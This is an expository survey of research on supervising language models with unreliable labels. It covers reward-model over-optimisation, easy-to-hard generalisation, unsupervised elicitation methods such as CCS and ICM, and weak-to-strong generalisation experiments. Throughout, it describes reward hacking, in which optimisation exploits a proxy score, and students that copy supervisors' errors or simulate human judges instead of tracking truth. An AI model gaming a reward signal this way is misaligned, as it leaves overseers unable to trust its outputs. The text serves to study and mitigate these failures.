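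Results from software agents are more mixed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a scorer to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task would succeed, using task outcomes rather than human opinions as the correct answers. On attempts by a model absent from the training data, the scorer scored 0.795 after training on one other model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two models' attempts, close to the 0.86 it reached on familiar models. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, it did no better than a version without the training, regardless of how much data it had trained on or how varied the training tasks were.

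Gains from training on a weaker model's labels can also fail to transfer, as in Le and colleagues' experiments.

### A gold reward model in place of people

When training causes the shift, optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates. The outputs usually improve at first, but with enough optimisation they can get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

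Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. It labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

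The gold score is the ground truth in this experiment, so the labels contain no errors. Any gap between the proxy and gold scores arises because the proxy fails to extend correct judgements to new answers. The experiment can't show what happens when the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues list this as its main limitation, since real labellers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

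The team optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method moves the outputs from where they started, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimised system.

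Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised system gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model does. If every answer from the optimised system is twice as likely as before, KL is log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues define the distance as d = √KL and fit the gold score R with two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

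The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. The original model's average gold score is 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

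| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 8.90 | 2.98 | 0.76 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table because a larger sample gives a higher maximum, so someone who saw only that score would choose the last row.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.48 when d is about 7.4, and falls to 0.88 by d = 15. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

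Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

The distance d from the original model is less useful for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same gain, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. A limit on d that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for the other.

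### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any proxy score is then noise, so answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1, and answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. As optimisation raises the proxy score, the average gold score rises half as fast but never falls.

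Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to features that predict quality in the training data but not elsewhere. If longer answers were better in every comparison used to train the proxy, it may reward length without limit, and optimisation will produce answers that are longer than is useful. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments with InstructGPT-style models.

### Larger reward models and more data

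Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation set in more slowly and the gold score peaked higher. The constants changed smoothly enough with proxy size that the team could predict the peak for a given proxy. Making the language model larger had less effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

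Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times instead of once made no difference. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

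√min(log M, K).

Allowing more KL drift, K, helps while K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimisation. The returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%, and each tenfold increase justifies about 2.3 more units of KL.

The team tested the data part of the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The trend also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

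Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts. They used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, and left tests with human judgements and actual policy training to future work.

### Remedies

Developers usually try to limit drift by subtracting a multiple of the KL from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Fluri and colleagues' proof about rare errors also showed that limiting drift guarantees little by itself.

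The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and Aouad and colleagues report that the study found the same rise and fall. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

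Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. If three models give an answer 3.0, 2.8 and 0.4, a cautious developer might use the lowest score instead of the average of 2.07. In an extension of Gao and colleagues' design, such ensembles reduced over-optimisation both with clean labels and with 25% label noise. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake. If all three overrate long answers, even the lowest score will be too high. Eisenstein et al. (2023) conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

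Making a reward model less sensitive to wording can also help. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on paraphrases, then used it and a standard reward model to each choose the best of 64 answers. A language model acting as judge rated the paraphrase-trained model's choices better in up to 59% of cases.

Fresh labels address the shift more directly. The developer optimises for a while, collects judgements on the new outputs, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by

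βd log k.

Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from two to four would add the same amount again. The team did not test this prediction, which comes from the fitted curve. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports, with a theoretical bound, the idea that comparisons of outputs close to those of the current language model can reduce the error caused by reward shift, though the analysis doesn't establish how many to collect. Christiano's low-stakes argument relies on the same kind of relabelling. In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model could supply correct labels for any output, however strange, but human labellers would have to judge outputs that optimisation had selected for scoring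 highly on a model of their own preferences.

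## Training on easy cases, or on no labels, and testing on hard ones

A developer who doesn't trust the labels on hard cases can train only on easy ones and rely on easy-to-hard generalisation. In the worked example, this means training the model on the short patches alone. The developer can also use no labels and try to extract answers that a pre-trained model already represents internally. Researchers call this *unsupervised elicitation*.

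Both strategies keep the labeller's bias towards tidy comments out of the training data. The model then has to extrapolate to unlabelled cases instead of improving on wrong labels, and it could still turn out to be a human simulator on those cases.

### Easy questions as training for hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the easy-to-hard strategy on questions with known answers. Their four datasets cover school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (MMLU), general-knowledge questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

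Difficulty has no single definition, so the researchers used seven measures. Six concern difficulty for people: grade level, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, for example, problems with two or three steps counted as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. The seventh is how hard a question is for smaller language models to learn. The hardest questions by one measure were often not the hardest by another, but models were less accurate on harder questions by every measure.

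The main tests used Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. The team either put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt or trained it on 160 examples, then tested it on hard questions only. They compared the results using the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with no examples).

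If the model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones, SGR is 80%, because easy examples give 8 of the 10 points gained from hard ones. SGR measures improvement from the strong model's unaided accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the weak supervisor's accuracy.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science gave an SGR of 74%, and examples from third-grade science gave 57%.

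Hase and colleagues also introduced labelling errors, at twice the rate on hard questions as on easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard MMLU questions than training on the hard ones. If hard questions cost twice as much to label, training on easy ones also usually gave more accuracy for the same labelling budget. The experiment set only the error rate, so it doesn't show what would happen if the errors in the hard labels followed a pattern that the model could learn.

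Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so the researchers think the examples bring out knowledge that the model acquired in pre-training. To check whether the examples merely showed the model what format to answer in, the team also tried trivial questions in the same format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, which suggests that format wasn't the whole explanation. But every test question had a known answer, and the model may have seen some of those answers in pre-training.

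### An evaluator for hard mathematics

A model might learn to recognise good solutions to hard problems more easily than it learns to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a dataset of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Using solutions to only the easy problems, they trained a generator, which writes solutions, and an evaluator, which scores them. The most useful evaluators judged each step of a solution as well as its final answer.

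The evaluator can help choose the final answer through *weighted voting*. Suppose the generator writes five solutions to a problem. Three give the answer 12, and the evaluator scores each of them 0.2. The other two give 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6. A majority vote would choose 12, but a weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and chooses 15, by 1.3 to 0.6.

With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter system that used the evaluator solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems. A generator of the same size, trained on easy problems, solved at most 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions. This comparison is rough because the numbers of solutions differ. Weighted voting also had a larger advantage on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

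The strategy worked for programming too. Sun and colleagues trained a generator and an evaluator on introductory problems, then tested them on problems typical of job interviews. With one attempt per problem, the 34-billion-parameter generator passed all the tests on 3.3% of problems. Having the evaluator choose from 16 attempts raised this to 10.7%.

The evaluator can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning on hard questions that have no solutions attached. In the main comparison for 7-billion-parameter models, most of the benefit was on easy problems:

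| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitating easy solutions, then reinforcement learning at all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The percentages imply that the test had about 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so reinforcement learning added about 23 correct answers on easy problems and 3 on hard ones. With a different training algorithm, adding hard questions lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. The voting results are much better evidence than these that the evaluator extrapolates.

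The table also shows that models trained only on easy solutions sometimes beat models trained on all of them. Training at every level therefore doesn't give a reliable ceiling, which is why Sun and colleagues didn't report a share of the gap recovered.

### Why a later study disagreed

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They defined difficulty by which questions language models get wrong, using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

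σ(θ − β).

The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability from public results for more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. On their scale, a model whose ability is one point above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right. They then divided each dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

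Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The gain shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model without the extra training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on neighbouring groups but deteriorated quickly on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

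Kordi and colleagues give several reasons for the difference from earlier work. Human measures of difficulty were poor predictors of difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore include many that are hard for models, which would make the gap between easy and hard sets smaller than it looks. Sorting questions into ten groups also allows wider gaps in difficulty than sorting them into easy, medium and hard.

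The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found good transfer with their model-based measure. The two studies also compared easy training with different baselines, hard training for Hase and colleagues and no training for Kordi and colleagues. If a model scores 50% untrained and 51% after either kind of training, SGR is 100%, but the gain over no training is only one point. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had only been pre-trained. An instruction-tuned model probably has less to gain from a small set of examples, and more to lose.

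For a developer who needs reliable labels, the relevant difficulty is how hard cases are for people to judge, and Hase and colleagues' results are closer to that situation. But if the cases people can label are also the easiest for the model, Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that training on them may do little to improve performance on the hardest cases.

### Contrast-consistent search

Methods without labels need some other signal of truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

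For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one version with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and record the model's internal activations for both. From each set of activations they subtract the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the word itself doesn't stand out. They then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that turns the activations into a probability that the version is true. If the two probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the question is

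(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
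| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. In their tests, the researchers reported whichever choice was more accurate, which uses a small amount of information from the correct labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to balance their answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when a model's answers got worse. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to make the model give more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

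Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features other than knowledge can satisfy the CCS loss. For example, if every prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks, a probe that gives probability 1 to the version Alice agrees with and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, however often Alice is wrong. In their experiments, CCS sometimes learned such features, and it performed much like unsupervised methods that don't use consistency. Its successes may therefore simply come from datasets in which truth is the most prominent difference between the two versions.

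### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), looks for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. If D is a set of cases with proposed labels, its score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the total log probability that the model gives to the cases' labels, with each label predicted after seeing all the other labelled cases. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The constant α sets the balance between them.

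Suppose D contains four solutions to mathematics problems. If the labels match the concept of correctness the model has learned, it might predict each label with probability 0.9, so P(D) = 4 log 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern it has learned, it might give each a probability of 0.5, so P(D) = −2.77. With α = 50, the usual starting value, the matching labels score about 118 points higher. However, the labels are also easy to predict if every solution is labelled "true", so the method needs the check for contradictions.

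Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so a program searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled cases, then repeatedly picks a case, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search. A change that lowers U by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10 and a 0.7% chance when T is 1. Accepting some of these changes early on helps the program escape from a bad start. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels the program has found.

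They compared the result with training on correct labels and with CCS, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other two tasks:

| Task | Comparison labels | Trained on comparison labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
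| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | One person's judgement per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Unlike the other results, a higher score on Alpaca means better prediction of what people prefer, because the test labels are majority votes of four people. Some of ICM's lead may come from avoiding the random errors in the single judgements used for comparison.

A task with a factual answer gives clearer evidence that a model can outperform human judgement. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify the man's. Five human annotators chose correctly about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.5% from training on correct labels.

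Wen and colleagues also tested whether other labels of the same accuracy would work as well as ICM's. They changed some correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Llama models did worse with these labels than with ICM's, probably because ICM's labels fit concepts the models already have.

The team then used a version of ICM with Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. A separate reward model from Anthropic's production training scored this assistant about as highly overall as one based on human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code. With 5,000 labels each, however, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult sets of test cases where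 most reward models were close to guessing, the model trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy.

ICM can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and had ICM pick which of two poems fit it better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the task pointed to this preference. Developers would therefore still need people to specify what they want and to check that the model has learned it.

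*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence can help. A flexible model can overfit a small set of labels, and preferring coherent answers limits this by favouring patterns that are likely under the pre-trained model. The paper argues that the pre-trained model is the best available guide to likely patterns because it was trained on the largest sample of data. But that data also contains people's mistakes. ICM's result shows that a model can still separate many common misconceptions from the truth, though people had already identified those misconceptions.

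### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make both strategies look too good. In those benchmarks, truth is often the most prominent feature, correct and incorrect cases are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

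The methods without labels included CCS and *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some examples and then uses those labelled examples as a guide when it labels again. Bootstrapping replaced ICM because it had been about as accurate in earlier work and used much less compute. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two things is larger.

To test the effect of prominent features other than truth, the researchers showed the 8-billion-parameter model one correct and one incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

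The LIAR dataset of political claims gave a similar result. Most methods' answers matched a claim's political leaning better than its truth, even when the model was asked whether the claim was factually correct. The only methods that avoided this combined many probes based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. When the model was asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

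Imbalanced training data hurt performance on a task where the model had to detect malicious computer commands. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, with 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. This probe doesn't use the unlabelled training set, so the imbalance can't affect it.

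Canavan and colleagues expected imbalance to be a particular problem for CCS. If every training solution is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, and subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". CCS did get worse when all the GSM8K solutions in training were correct. The same argument applies when all of them are incorrect, but CCS then did as well as it had on balanced data, or better, which surprised the researchers.

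For questions without an answer, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and intermediate ones to the opinions. The researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the scores for the mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores for mathematics and politics. If the opinions all score close to the mathematics average, the result approaches 100%. If both kinds of case have the same spread and average, it is 50%. No method without labels on the test task reached 60%, even though some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. They were about as confident about opinions as about arithmetic.

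The researchers tried two changes. The first was to train a single probe on the CCS loss and easy labelled cases together, so that the easy cases would steer it away from irrelevant features. The second was to combine 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with each other or their performance on the easy cases. Some combinations helped with some features, as on LIAR, but none was reliable across the tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, had earlier proposed grouping similar activations before subtracting averages, but this made no appreciable difference to CCS when a professor endorsed an answer.

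These tests are limited because they didn't include ICM or any method that fine-tunes the whole model. A probe trained on simple comparisons also has further to extrapolate than a model trained on high-school questions and tested on college ones. The mixture of arithmetic and politics is artificial too, and part of what CCS learned was the difference between the two subjects.

Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had correct labels for their test cases. They even used labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A developer using such a method to find malicious code that no person can recognise would not have those labels, and might not discover that the method had failed until the code did damage.

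## Experiments with weak models as supervisors

Developers can avoid unreliable labels by training a model only on easy cases or without labels, or they can train on the unreliable labels and rely on weak-to-strong generalisation. To test the second approach directly, researchers would need people to label tasks beyond their ability, and another source for the correct answers. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing the people with small language models. The design works with any two models of unequal ability and needs no human labellers, so other teams can repeat it quickly and change one part at a time.

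### The OpenAI experiments

The researchers first fine-tune a small pre-trained model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to half of a dataset. The weak supervisor then predicts answers for the other half, and the researchers fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on these predictions, called weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling used to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

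All the models shared GPT-4's general design and pre-training data. The largest was GPT-4 itself, which used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. The table gives the results of ordinary training on weak labels.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | A yes or no, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
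| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the student was only somewhat larger |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every combination of models and tasks. On the language datasets, PGR rose with the size of the student. But it was low on the preference data, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably work badly on superhuman models without further research.

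The chess results also show a weakness of PGR, which compares the student with its supervisor but not with the same model before fine-tuning. The pre-training data included many chess games, and the larger models could solve puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with very weak supervisors became less accurate after fine-tuning, and PGR doesn't measure this loss. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student 50% before fine-tuning and 35% after it, and the ceiling model 80%. PGR is then 15/60 = 25%, although fine-tuning on the weak labels lowered the student's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

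### The confidence loss

Ordinary training rewards the student for matching its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, that also rewards the student for holding to its own verdicts. In effect, it replaces each weak label with a mixture:

training target = (1 − α)w + αs.

Here w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and s is the student's current verdict, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

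If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.6 and the student predicts no, the target is 0.6 at the start of training, 0.48 when α reaches 0.2, and 0.3 when it reaches 0.5. From then on, the target favours the student's answer unless the supervisor is completely certain. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, when the student learns from them what the task is, and the student can overrule them later.

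A student that learned to answer yes to everything could also be very confident. To prevent this, the researchers round its predictions so that half of the cases in each batch count as yes. This relies on their datasets containing equal numbers of both answers. They note that the balancing is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On several datasets, the student almost matched the ceiling. For smaller students, the loss worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because their own predictions were less reliable.

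### Bootstrapping and extra training on dialogue

*Bootstrapping* replaces one large step in ability with several small ones. A small model labels cases for a somewhat larger one, which labels new cases for a still larger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, with two models between the first supervisor and the final student and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR rose, especially for the larger students.

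Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on the preference data. The researchers expected this, because small steps can help only if PGR falls as the gap between student and supervisor widens. That happened in chess, but not in the other two tasks.

On the preference data, it also helped to train the student to predict the text of the conversations before training it on weak labels. The student was not told which replies people had preferred. This extra training was meant to make the qualities of a reply more prominent in the model's representations. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student examples of better answers than its supervisor could recognise.

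### Copying the supervisor's errors

In theory, a sufficiently flexible student with unlimited weak labels ends up matching its supervisor everywhere. Burns and colleagues saw this process begin in students much larger than their supervisors. A student's accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before the end of the first epoch, meaning before it had seen every training case once. Each case was still new to the student, so it was learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual cases.

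Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A developer who has only weak labels can stop when the student best predicts a held-out set of them, which gained about 5 points on the language datasets. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels on those datasets.

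The researchers also found that students usually agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them and the training rewarded them for copying them.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model cannot easily fit a smaller model's errors when fine-tuning data is limited. If so, the kind of error should matter as well as the error rate. They tested this by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal features, using three kinds of weak labels.

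| Source of the weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that used only some of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct labels, flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as that supervisor's | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's labels with random flips added | About as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips |

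The student removed the random errors and kept the learnable ones, as in the worked example about code patches.

In a more extreme test, they made the weak labels trivial to copy by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every question, to match the weak label, and then asked for the student's answer. With ordinary training, average PGR was 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

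A student that copies errors may still have learned something useful about the correct answers. On some of the language datasets, the team fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the students' internal activations. This classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. But the linear classifier needed correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a developer without them could extract those answers.

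### Differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments differ from the case they care about, in which people supervise a model more capable than themselves. Both could make the results look too good.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls one difference between its experiments and the supervision of future models *imitation saliency*. A future model will have read enormous amounts of human writing, and will probably have detailed representations of what people think and where they go wrong. GPT-4's pre-training did not teach it to predict a small network's mistakes in the same way. Learning to simulate human supervisors may therefore be much easier than copying a weak model was in these experiments. The test with the added sentence suggests what could happen then, since it made the supervisor's opinion as easy to report as possible.

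The other is *pre-training leakage*. The student's pre-training data came from people who could do the tasks well, and probably included questions much like the test questions. The chess games in that data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. The weak labels may only have brought out good answers that the student had already seen. No such examples would exist for a task that nobody can do.

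The team tested the effect of leakage with image recognition. The strong models, called DINO, had learned from images without labels. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier trained on those labels and a DINO model's features reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so PGR was 41.5%. The student can't have been repeating image labels from its pre-training, because there were none. But DINO's features already separated many kinds of object, and a strong model's features may not already separate safe code from dangerous code.

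The design has other limits because the experimenters know the ground truth and use it to train the supervisor, calculate the ceiling and choose between methods. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this work, so good results there are less likely to come from repeated tuning. A developer without correct answers couldn't check a method this way.

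The supervisor in these experiments is a small neural network that makes errors because it lacks capacity. Human errors can also come from fatigue, or from being swayed by a confident tone or tidy comments. The experiments can therefore show that a student model sometimes corrects systematic errors, and they allow a fair comparison of training methods on a given set of weak labels, but they can't show how often a student model would correct the errors that people make. As one check, the researchers propose having third-grade schoolchildren supervise their strongest models.

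### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The team started with 25 datasets, including the 22 from OpenAI's study, and dropped four on which every model was almost perfect. PGR was positive on all of the remaining 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models, or on the student and supervisor coming from the same model family.

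The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. The method beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if each dataset were a coin toss. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The drops on the datasets where it did worse must therefore have been fairly large compared with the gains elsewhere. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a range of sizes where OpenAI had also found little benefit.

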